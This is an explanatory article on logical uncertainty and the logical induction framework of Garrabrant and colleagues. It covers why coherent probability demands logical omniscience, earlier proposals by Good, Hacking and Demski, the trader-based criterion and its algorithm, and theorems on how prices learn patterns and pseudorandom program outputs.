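# Logical induction, logical counterfactuals and pseudorandom choice

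## What does it mean to be uncertain about the output of a known program?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that already follows from what one knows. The usual example is a computer program's output, which the code and input determine but which someone who has both may still not know because nobody has run the program. Logical induction, a theory that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published in 2016, is one way to assign probabilities to such facts. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if such a fact were different, for instance if a program returned 1 where it in fact returns 0. Decision theory involves both topics, because an agent that is itself a program has to weigh actions that its own code rules out. Pseudorandom choice is a proposed remedy for the problems this causes, in which the agent picks its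 action using a computation whose result the relevant predictors cannot foresee.

A program is deterministic when its code and input fix every step, so it always returns the same output for the same input. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. A person who knows which algorithm the computer runs can be unsure of the output for two reasons. They may not know the input, perhaps because it was set by a coin toss they did not see. Or they may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it. For example, the program might return the parity (even or odd) of the 87,653rd digit of π, which they have never computed.

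Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, since somebody has to look at the coin to learn how it landed. Reasoning alone is enough to work out the digit, so uncertainty about it is logical.

Most real cases mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the program takes a coin toss (1 for heads, 0 for tails), adds it to the digit and returns the parity of the sum, and suppose the coin lands heads nine times in ten. A person who has neither seen the coin nor computed the digit should assign 50% to "even". Looking at the coin leaves this probability at 50%. Computing the digit instead changes it to 10% if the digit is even or 90% if it is odd, and doing both makes the person certain.

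In that example, the 50% for the digit's parity looks as sensible as the 90% for the coin, but standard probability theory allows only the 90%.

### Why coherence demands certainty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists the usual axioms: no probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims holds is the sum of their probabilities. To apply these axioms to programs, one assigns probabilities to sentences, such as "this program returns 0 on input 7", in a formal language that can express arithmetic.

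The problem comes from one consequence of the axioms, which is that if φ implies ψ, then P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove this among the elementary properties in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. If φ implies ψ, then φ and not-ψ are incompatible, so the probability that one or the other holds is P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ). This sum cannot exceed 1, so P(φ) cannot exceed P(ψ).

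Now let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem, because anyone with enough patience can derive it from the axioms of arithmetic by computing the digit. Given those axioms, every statement implies every theorem. In particular, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and φ gets probability 0. In neither case does a perfect Bayesian give φ a probability of 10%, as a sensible person who had not computed the digit would.

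An assignment of probabilities to sentences is *coherent* when it gives every theorem probability 1, every contradiction probability 0, and the disjunction of incompatible sentences the sum of their probabilities. The logician Haim Gaifman formalised the idea in 1964. Equivalently, a coherent assignment spreads a total weight of 1 over "worlds", the complete and consistent ways of settling every sentence of the language as true or false, and P(φ) is the weight of the worlds in which φ is true. Every world has the same 87,653rd digit, because any other digit contradicts arithmetic, so a coherent assignment must give that digit probability 1.

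A reasoner can assign probabilities to a digit of π it hasn't computed by treating "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on as ten unanalysed outcomes, like the faces of a ten-sided die, and giving each 10%. The rules of probability allow this, and it works for a single digit. But a reasoner who treats all claims this way ignores the logical connections between them, so it can't use the fact that, say, two programs compute the same function or one calls the other. A useful theory has to represent uncertainty while keeping those connections.

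Philosophers call the demand for certainty about everything that follows from one's beliefs *logical omniscience*. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) repeats an example of Gaifman's that shows how harsh this demand is. Marin Mersenne, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, which turned out in 1903 to be false. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, this mistake implies that 0 = 1. By the standard of coherence, his beliefs were therefore no better than those of someone who cannot add, which seems wrong.

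The classical defence of the axioms is that anyone with incoherent probabilities is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together lose that person money whatever happens. But Garrabrant and colleagues take up the philosopher Ellery Eells's observation that, with logical facts, a bookmaker can guarantee a win just by knowing a theorem that the other party does not. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can trade bets on "it is a 7" at ten cents on the dollar and be certain to win, which shows only that the bookmaker has done more arithmetic.

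So it is natural to limit the bookmaker's arithmetic too. The standard limit in computer science is *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps an algorithm needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat this as the rough boundary of efficient computation, since a procedure that needs 2ⁿ steps quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Logical induction starts from the requirement that no polynomial-time betting strategy can make unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a bounded amount.

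### Earlier proposals

The statistician I. J. Good discussed degrees of belief about mathematical theorems in a short section of *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), and his system as a whole leaves some room for them. For Good, a degree of belief depends on the proposition, the believer's assumptions, and the believer's state of mind at that moment. He counts a body of beliefs as reasonable until someone finds a contradiction in it. This standard is looser than coherence, which rules out even contradictions that nobody has found.

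In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a weakening in a similar spirit, on which the rule P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) applies to a reasoner only once they know that φ implies ψ. This removes the absurdity about Mersenne. Garrabrant and colleagues object that it doesn't tell the reasoner what probabilities to have before they have a proof, which is when they need them.

In the meantime, a reasoner can use two kinds of evidence, which MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* treats as separate tasks. The first is how claims are related, which the reasoner may know without knowing which claims are true. For example, one program can't have two different outputs, so the probabilities of those outputs should not sum to more than 1. The second is how often similar claims have turned out to be true. The 10% for a digit of π comes from this second kind, which is vaguer because someone has to decide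 which claims count as similar.

Demski's 2012 proposal generates theories at random. The procedure draws sentences one after another from a simple random grammar, forever, and discards any sentence that contradicts those already accepted. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the resulting list. Provable sentences never contradict the accepted ones, so each eventually appears and has probability 1. The distribution is therefore coherent and, like any other coherent distribution, logically omniscient.

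No program can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent, so Demski approximates the probability with an algorithm that searches for a contradiction for a limited time t after each draw and removes the newest sentence if it finds one. A round ends when either the sentence of interest or its negation appears, and t increases for the next round. The proportion of rounds that end in favour of the sentence converges to its true probability.

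While t is too small to compute the 87,653rd digit, "it is even" and "it is odd" can both pass the check, and the running proportion expresses real uncertainty about which is true. When t is large enough, the false statement starts to fail. The logical uncertainty is therefore present while the calculation is unfinished, but absent from the distribution it approaches. Logical induction follows the same pattern.

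Demski conceded one defect. Seeing more and more instances of a general law does not drive the probability of the law to 1. Hutter and colleagues made exactly this a requirement, and their analysis of when it can be met rests on conditional probability. The *conditional probability* of φ given ψ is

P(φ | ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ),

provided that P(ψ) is greater than 0. Let the law be "all ravens are black". It implies each of its instances, so its probability given that the first n ravens are black is simply P(law) / P(first n are black). That ratio approaches 1 exactly when two things hold: the law has a positive probability to begin with, and the probability of the first n instances sinks towards the probability of the law and no lower.

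A reasoner can easily fail to learn a general law from examples. If they treat each raven's color as an independent toss of a fair coin, then after a million black ravens the next is still 50% likely to be black, and the law that all ravens are black always has probability 0. If they start by giving 10% to the law and 90% to the coin-tossing hypothesis, ten black ravens raise the law to about 99%. Hutter and colleagues proved that some coherent distribution learns every general law that has a suitable model, including laws about infinitely many numbers. They noted that many of the operations involved are incomputable, and left open how to approximate them.

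Will Sawin and Abram Demski found in 2013 that the obstacle was one of principle. Their result concerns Π₁ and Π₂ sentences. A Π₁ sentence says that every x has some property, where a computation can check each instance. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that...". An example is the twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number there is a pair of primes two apart. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), an agent that converges to probability 1 on true Π₁ sentences as it sees their instances, and has some plausible coherence properties, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π₂ sentences. The technical report's title restricts this result to computable distributions.

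Roughly, a computable process can settle every Π₁ sentence in the limit by believing each one until it finds a counterexample. But coherence also requires the process to respect everything the true Π₁ sentences jointly imply, and guessing and revising is not enough to work that out.

Garrabrant and colleagues restate the result as a conflict between four goals: a computable method, a very weak form of coherence, growing certainty about true Π₁ sentences, and *non-dogmatism*, the avoidance of extreme beliefs that have no basis in proof. If full coherence in the limit is required, the first and third goals are already incompatible. Hutter's distribution gives up computability, while logical induction gives up certainty about general laws. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues state in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that a logical inductor's limiting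 probability stays below 1 for every sentence its axioms do not prove. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, a logical inductor will never become certain of it, however many even numbers it checks.

This restriction is less serious for the outputs of programs than it sounds. It applies to "This program never halts" because that is a Π₁ sentence. But if a program halts on a given input, a finite computation settles what it returns, and any method that is coherent in the limit ends up certain of the answer. The remaining dispute is about which probabilities a reasoner should have before then.

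### Two questions about one program

The question of what a known program will return has a true answer, which a reasoner can estimate and then check by running the program. Asking what would follow if the program returned something else is different, because the supposition contradicts arithmetic. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so any answer would be formally correct. Mathematicians give more specific answers. Garrabrant and colleagues note that mathematicians asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false tend to say that there would be non-modular elliptic curves, which is a reasonable and informative answer. Philosophers call such claims *counterpossibles*.

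Conditional probability handles the second question badly. Once the reasoner knows the output, every other output has probability 0, so conditioning on one means dividing by 0. Before then, the conditional probability is defined, but it is far from obvious why it would be a good answer.

An agent that chooses between actions needs to answer both questions about itself. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program that can return *a* or *b*. The *expected value* of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Conditional on "my program returns *a*", the agent expects 10 units with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Conditional on "my program returns *b*", it expects 4 units for certain. The expected values are 3 and 4, so it returns *b*. Its code was always going to return *b*, so the sentence "my program returns *a*" was false from the start, just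 as 1 + 1 = 3 is false. Yet the agent's choice depended on the figure of 3 units, which was an answer to the second question. If that figure had been 5, the agent would have returned *a*.

In 2015, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein drew attention to decision procedures that reason about themselves in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a theory of logical uncertainty should, among other things, give sensible answers to counterpossible questions. They call it "interesting but unclear" whether their own theory does.

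## How does a logical inductor set and revise its probabilities?

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. For each sentence φ, a share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A reasoner who gives φ a probability of 30% must buy these shares from, or sell them to, anyone who asks, at 30 cents each. If the reasoner's probabilities miss some pattern, a trader that uses the pattern can make money. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of price lists, one for each day, from which no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues define these terms exactly and give an algorithm that produces such prices.

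### Proofs, prices and worlds

Time runs in days, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A *deductive process* outputs theorems over time. Dₙ is the finite set of sentences it has output by day n, and no sentence is ever removed. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. Each day, the reasoner writes down a finite list of sentences with a price for each. Unlisted sentences have a price of 0.

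Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner's work to filling in a spreadsheet, with one row for each sentence and one column for each day. Recording the prices day by day separates what the reasoner has already worked out from what it could still work out. Most people can tell at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count if the sum contains dozens of ones. Today's column contains their current belief about the long sum, and tomorrow's may differ because they have counted in the meantime.

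A share also needs a value before anyone knows whether its sentence is true, so the theory uses *worlds*. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly, so that φ and not-φ never hold together. The worlds used to define coherence must meet a much stricter condition. A plausible world can make the 87,653rd digit of π both a 3 and a 7, until the deductive process publishes theorems that rule this out. The weaker condition is useful because a computer can check it with a truth table for any finite set of sentences. As the theorems accumulate, fewer worlds remain plausible.

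### Traders

A *trader* is a program that places an order each day to buy or sell some number of shares at that day's prices. In one example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the prices are 90 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", 5 cents for "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and 98 cents for Goldbach's conjecture. The trader buys four shares of the first and sells three of the second and one of the third, for a net cost of 4 × 90 − 3 × 5 − 98 = 247 cents.

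The value of that trade depends on the world. A trader that sells a share must pay $1 if the sentence is true. Suppose the deductive process has published nothing about 1 + 1. Then some plausible world makes 1 + 1 = 2 false and Goldbach's conjecture true, and in that world the trader owes $1 on the share it sold and is down by $3.47. Once the process publishes "1 + 1 = 2", that world is no longer plausible. The four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" are now worth $4 in every plausible world, so the trader makes a profit either way, of $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false or 53 cents if it is true.

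A trader's order is a formula with prices as variables, so the number of shares it buys can depend on what they cost. For example, one trader compares the price of φ with the price of not-not-φ, which must have the same truth value. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, and the number of shares it trades of each equals the difference in price. If φ costs 40 cents and not-not-φ costs 50, it trades a tenth of a share of each and gains one cent in every plausible world. This strategy uses no information about whether φ is true or what φ means.

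The formula must be continuous, which means that a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. Without this rule, some sentences would have no safe price. Suppose a sentence χ is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Logicians can construct such a sentence by a standard technique. A trader that buys one share of χ when the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise would profit at any price. At 49 cents, for example, χ is true, so the trader pays 49 cents for a share worth $1. At 50 cents χ is false, so the trader sells a worthless share for 50 cents. A continuous order can't jump from buying to selling. If it buys at one price and sells at another, then at some price in between it does neither, and the reasoner can set that price.

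### What counts as exploitation

After day n, the value of a trader's holdings in a world W is the sum of its gains and losses on every trade so far:

Vₙ(W) = Σ Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)).

The sum runs over every day i up to n and every sentence φ. Tᵢ(φ) is the number of shares of φ the trader bought on day i, negative if it sold them. Pᵢ(φ) is the price that day, and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false.

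A trader *exploits* the prices if the values Vₙ(W), taken over every day n and every world W that is plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. This means the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, say $5, in any world not yet ruled out at the time, while its possible gains have no limit.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 11. By day 10 the trader has spent $5, and its ten shares are still worthless in some plausible world. From day 11 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world. After 1,000 days the trader is up by $500, having never risked more than $5.

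A trader can also exploit the prices without holding any share that ever pays out. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ can be proved on its own. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", the holdings are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit.

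The definition counts a trader's gains even if they are only possible. Suppose the price of a sentence approaches 0, but the axioms don't refute the sentence. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, the next at 25 cents or less, the next at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It spends at most $1 in total, but its number of shares grows without limit, and there is always a plausible world in which they all pay out. This trader exploits the prices, so a logical inductor's price for a sentence can't approach 0 unless the axioms refute that sentence.

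### How the criterion differs from the classical one

The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. It weakens two parts of the classical rule against Dutch books, under which any guaranteed loss counts, however small, and the bookmaker may know any amount of mathematics.

The logical induction criterion forbids only unlimited losses. A trader's code can contain a table of the first million digits of π, and such a trader will profit from a reasoner that hasn't computed those digits yet. But the table is finite, so the profit is finite. If the criterion ruled out finite profits, the reasoner would have to know the contents of every such table from the start, which brings back logical omniscience. The drawback is that the criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor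 remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so a reasoner could set absurd prices for a thousand years and still satisfy the definition.

The criterion also limits the traders' computing time. On day n, a trader must produce its order in a number of steps that is polynomial in n, so it gets more time each day. The limit applies only to writing the order, so a trader may bet on a sentence it could never check, provided it can write the sentence down quickly.

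Without a limit on the traders' running time, no computable prices could satisfy the criterion. To see why, suppose each day has its own version of the sentence χ, which is true exactly when its price that day is below 50 cents. A trader with enough time could run the reasoner's own program to calculate that price beforehand, then submit a fixed order to buy one share if the price will be below 50 cents, or to sell one otherwise. The order is continuous because it doesn't vary with the quoted price once it has been submitted. The trader would gain at least 50 cents on each bet. The reasoner can prevent this only if its program takes longer to run than the traders are allowed.

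The choice of polynomial time for the limit matters less. In their 2017 summary, Garrabrant and colleagues call it "not crucial to the definition". A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give a logical inductor that runs faster but misses more patterns. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice "rather arbitrary" and proves that the original kind already contains stronger ones. The prices from a sufficiently sparse selection of days withstand traders that run in exponential time, because a running time that is exponential in the number of days kept is only polynomial in the much larger number of days that have passed.

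### Making money with limited risk

Suppose a tenth of the sentences in some sequence are true. For example, the nth sentence might be "the digit of π at position A(n) is a 7", where the function A grows so quickly that nobody can compute the digit by day n. If the reasoner prices each sentence at 5 cents, a trader can profit without computing any digits. It buys one share of each of the first 1,000 sentences for a total of $50. About 100 of the shares will eventually pay $1 each, so it gets back about $100.

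Yet this trader doesn't exploit the prices if it keeps buying every day, because it buys much faster than the deductive process settles the sentences. If the process has settled none of them by day 1,000, some plausible world makes all 1,000 false, and in that world the trader is down by $50. By day 1,000,000 it could be down by almost $50,000. Its possible losses have no bound, even though it makes money on average.

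To fix this, the trader has to limit its open shares, meaning shares in sentences that are not yet settled. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that never holds more than one open share. If it holds 0.4 of a share, it can buy at most 0.6 more. To keep its order continuous, it buys its full allowance when the price is below one threshold, nothing when the price is above a higher one, and part of its allowance in between. For sentences that are true a tenth of the time, the thresholds could be 6 and 8 cents. The trader would then buy its full allowance at 5 cents and half of it at 7 cents.

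The trader also has to check which of its positions are still open. A full check could take more time than it has, so it uses a test with a fixed limit on the number of steps. This test sometimes reports a sentence as open after the process has settled it, which only delays the next purchase, but it never reports an open sentence as settled.

With these rules, the trader's open shares never put more than 5 cents at risk. Each share it buys gains 95 cents if the sentence is true and loses 5 cents if it is false, so the average profit is 0.1 × 95 − 0.9 × 5 = 5 cents. The trader may begin with a long run of false sentences, but as long as a tenth of the sentences it buys are true in the long run, its total profit eventually grows past every limit, so its losses are bounded. Since its gains are unbounded, the trader exploits the prices, and a logical inductor therefore can't go on pricing these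 sentences at 5 cents. The trader may have to wait centuries between purchases, but the criterion sets no limit on how long the profits can take.

A trader can also break the lower bound while profiting on every trade. Suppose the price of φ swings forever between 40 and 60 cents. A trader buys 10 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. Buying the third batch takes $400, and the trader has made only $22 so far, so it would be down $378 if φ turned out to be false. Each round puts more at risk than the last. A trader that limits itself to one share makes less on each swing, but its risk is bounded and it still exploits the prices, so a logical inductor's prices can't swing like this forever.

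### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion. They prove this by constructing an algorithm from three subroutines, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker takes a single trader's order for the day and finds prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. Suppose two traders are trading shares in one sentence at price p. The first orders 3(0.8 − p) shares, so it buys when the price is below 80 cents and sells when it is above. The second orders 0.4 − p shares. Treated as a single trader, they order 2.8 − 4p shares, which is zero when p = 0.7. At 70 cents, the first trader buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3 of a share, so the reasoner on the other side ends up with no shares and cannot lose money. The price is closer to 80 cents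 than to 40 because the first trader's order responds three times as strongly to the price.

An order usually covers many sentences, and the demand for one may depend on the prices of all the others. For this case MarketMaker relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous function from a cube of any finite dimension into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Here each point is a list of prices between 0 and 1, one for each sentence in the order. The function adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.

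At a fixed point, the function leaves each sentence's price unchanged, so the trader either orders none of that sentence's shares, buys them at $1, or sells them at $0. A share always pays between $0 and $1, so the trader can't gain from any of these in any world. Orders must be continuous because Brouwer's theorem requires it.

For the two traders, the function takes p to 2.8 − 3p, cut off at 0 and 1, and it leaves 0.7 unchanged. Starting from 0.6, applying the function repeatedly gives 1, then 0, then 1 again, and so on forever, so it never reaches 0.7. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to find it. MarketMaker therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The trader can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on, so its total gain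 never exceeds $1.

So MarketMaker can stop any one trader from making unlimited money. The next step is to combine all the efficient traders into one, but adding up their orders isn't enough. If the sentence in the example above is true, the first trader gains 9 cents and the second loses 9 cents, so the combined trader gains nothing. If this happens every day with a new sentence, the first trader makes unlimited money while the second's losses keep the total at zero.

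Budgeter prevents this by capping each trader's losses. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and copies the trader's orders until one of them could take the total loss beyond b in some plausible world. It scales that order down so that the total loss is at most b, then stops trading permanently. A trader that always keeps its possible losses below b is unaffected. Every trader that exploits the prices has some bound on its losses, so a large enough budget leaves its orders unchanged.

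TradingFirm adds up the orders of budgeted traders, drawn from a list of every efficient trader. No program can determine in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. Each day, TradingFirm runs each program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows, and treats it as ordering nothing if it hasn't produced a valid order by then. The k-th trader on the list joins on day k. TradingFirm runs a copy of that trader with each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies the copy's orders by 2^(−k−b), so traders further down the list and copies with larger budgets start with less influence.

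The algorithm then repeats two steps every day. TradingFirm produces its combined order from the past prices, and MarketMaker sets the new prices in response. No trader can exploit these prices, because every trader's winnings are limited. The firm's total gain always stays below $1. After scaling, a copy of trader k with budget b can lose at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars, and these amounts sum to $2 over all values of k and b. A copy's scaled winnings can come only from the firm's total gain and the other copies' losses, so they are less than $3. Before scaling, its winnings are less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This limit is finite for every trader, which is enough to meet the criterion. But for the twentieth trader with a budget of $10 it is about $3.2 billion, so the proof provides very little information about how well the prices will do in any given period.

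### How theorems change the prices

MarketMaker does not use the output of the deductive process, and its guarantee covers every world, including those that contradict arithmetic. New theorems therefore affect the prices only through the traders, whose programs can check what the process has proved and change their orders accordingly. A theorem also rules out some worlds, which can make a possible loss certain.

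To see how losses move a price, suppose the two traders from the earlier example start with equal weight and trade on a new sentence every day, and each sentence turns out to be true by the next morning. At 70 cents the second trader loses 9 cents a day. After eleven days it has lost 99 cents, and on the twelfth its copy with a $1 budget drops out. That copy carried half of the trader's total weight, because the copies' weights are proportional to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The combined order is now 3(0.8 − p) + 0.5(0.4 − p), and the price rises to about 74 cents. Each further dollar the second trader loses halves its remaining weight and moves the price closer to 80 cents.

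These two traders alone would never push the price above 80 cents, since neither buys above it. But TradingFirm's list contains every efficient trader, including some that order 1 − p shares of every sentence in this sequence. As long as the sentences keep turning out true, these traders make money until the price is close to $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues took the idea of combining many simple strategies from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964. Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence of data by considering every computable hypothesis about it, giving simpler hypotheses more weight at first and then shifting weight to those that predict well. Each trader in a logical inductor has access to the prices that result from everyone's orders and can correct one kind of mistake in them, as the trader that compares φ with not-not-φ does, without having to make predictions. The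 algorithm can therefore combine many partial corrections without any trader having a complete view of mathematics. It doesn't have to interpret the sentences either. The deductive process gives it only information of the form "sentence 8,517 is false" or "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true".

### What the algorithm costs to run

The existence theorem shows that the prices are computable, but not that computing them is practical. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* explains that "computable" means only that a machine with unbounded memory and time could carry out the steps. MarketMaker's search is impractical even in a small example. Suppose the combined order mentions just 20 sentences and MarketMaker considers only prices in whole cents. It has to check about 10⁴⁰ possible lists of prices, each against about a million combinations of truth values. The real search may also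 need much finer fractions than cents, because the allowed gain halves every day.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give the algorithm's running time, which depends on the order in which it lists the traders and the fractions. They chose their definitions to make the proofs clear rather than the program fast. A better algorithm could save a great deal of time, but none can compute all of a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time. If one did, an efficient trader could run it to learn the day's price for χ in advance. The trader would then exploit the prices by betting accordingly and keeping to one open share at a time.

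There is also no general way to calculate how long the prices take to become accurate. The price of every theorem approaches $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor, no computable formula can take a sentence and a margin of error, such as 1 cent, and give a day after which the price is within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. If such a formula existed, a program could use it to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. The program would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a day after the formula's deadline on which the price was still too low. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the price stays below $1 by some margin, so the second search succeeds. But Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can decide whether every given sentence is a theorem.

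Another limitation is that a user interested in Goldbach's conjecture, for example, can't make the algorithm prioritize related sentences, and the algorithm has no method of its own for setting priorities. It works through every efficient strategy by brute force. For these reasons, Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

"Logical Induction" expresses the hope that its algorithm will be useful in the way that Solomonoff's theory has been. Solomonoff's method isn't even computable, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in statistics and machine learning. For logical induction, the paper suggests choosing a narrow field of reasoning and a small set of very fast traders, then finding approximately stable prices with a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess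 by many small steps. The paper leaves open whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns in practice.

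## What does a logical inductor learn about the outputs of programs?

The logical induction criterion constrains prices heavily in the long run, but not on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues derive dozens of theorems from it, mostly by showing that if the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could use the defect to make unlimited money at limited risk. For a program that takes too long to run, the theorems imply that prices come to reflect every regularity in its outputs that an efficient trader could use. If there is no such regularity, the price of each output settles at the frequency of that output.

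### Where prices end up

The price of every sentence φ approaches a limit, written P∞(φ), because a trader could exploit a price that swung forever, as in the earlier example of 40 and 60 cents.

The limiting prices are also coherent if the deductive process eventually publishes every theorem of some consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic. If the price of a theorem stayed below $1, a trader could profit by buying a share every day, like the earlier trader who bought "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents.

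Another trader enforces the addition rule. Suppose a program may never halt, and the price of "it returns 0" approaches 30 cents, that of "it returns 1" approaches 40, and that of "it returns 0 or 1" approaches 80. Once the process has published that the program can't return both, the trader buys a share of each single output, for 70 cents in all, and sells a share of "0 or 1" for 80. The payoffs cancel whatever the program does, so the trader keeps 10 cents and repeats the trade the next day.

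Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee by itself. Demski's algorithm also has it, and a reasoner can eventually get every theorem right by pricing every sentence at $0 and raising the price to $1 when a proof is found. Such a reasoner knows nothing about a program's output until someone has run the program.

### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

*Provability induction* is the theorem that separates logical inductors from that reasoner. Suppose a program can write down φₙ, the nth sentence in a sequence, in time polynomial in n. However long the proofs are, Pₙ(φₙ), the price of φₙ on day n, approaches $1 if every φₙ is a theorem and $0 if every φₙ is refutable.

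For example, suppose a program prg takes an enormous time on every input and always returns 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For each particular n, the sentence "prg returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is still provable, because running the program is a proof. Writing the sentence is also quick, even though running prg is not. So the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, even if the deductive process doesn't publish that sentence until day 2ⁿ, which is day 1,048,576 for the twentieth sentence.

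If the theorem failed, the price would drop below some level, say 95 cents, on infinitely many days. A trader could then buy a share on one of those days, wait for the process to publish the sentence, and only then look for another bargain. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never risk more than 95 cents at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this learning to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who often stated results without proving them. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before he had a proof.

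Looking at the nth sentence on day n is an arbitrary choice. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form a sequence of theorems too, so by the same theorem the inductor eventually learns the pattern at two sentences a day, or n² sentences by day n. A further theorem shows that prices stay at the right level once they reach it.

A logical inductor's predictions about program outputs matter for programs that have to act on what they know about other programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces logical induction through FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. According to *Math for AI safety*, FairBot and its variants with limited computing time can only tell whether they found the proof within their budget. A logical inductor assigns a probability to the statement that the other program will cooperate, whether or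 not a proof has been found.

Prices also come to satisfy relations between sentences whose truth is still unknown. On each input, prg returns exactly one of 0, 1 and 2, so the total price of the three outputs on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If the prices were 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and would eventually have to pay out exactly $1. The same holds for any linear inequality between truth values, as long as an efficient program can list the cases. If prg returns 0 whenever a helper program returns an error, the price of "prg returns 0" will end up no lower than the price of "the helper returns an error". If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices will add up to about $3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

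None of this determines how the dollar divides between the outputs 0, 1 and 2.

### Outputs that look random

If no efficient method can predict the next output, the sensible probability to assign each possible output is its frequency. Turning this into a theorem requires defining what it means for a fixed sequence to look random, which Garrabrant and colleagues define relative to a class of tests.

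A test gives every sentence in the sequence a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the test simply selects an infinite subsequence. Let tₙ be 1 if φₙ is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. After n sentences, the weighted frequency of truth is

(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + ... + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ).

The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p* relative to a class of tests if this quantity approaches p for every test in the class. This means no test in the class can select a subsequence whose sentences are true more often or less often than the rest.

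For logical inductors, the class contains every test for which an efficient program writes the weights as continuous formulas in the prices so far. One such test selects the even inputs. Another selects the inputs on which a related sentence costs more than 50 cents, using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. If prg returns 2 more often on inputs where the helper program returns 17, and an efficient test can select those inputs, then the sequence "prg returns 2 on input n" is not pseudorandom. Because the tests may use the prices, whether a sequence is pseudorandom depends on the inductor. An inductor's prices can take far longer than polynomial time to compute, so they may contain information that no efficient program could find alone.

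The theorem has three conditions: an efficient program can write the sentences, the theory proves or refutes each of them, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p relative to this class. If these conditions hold, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p.

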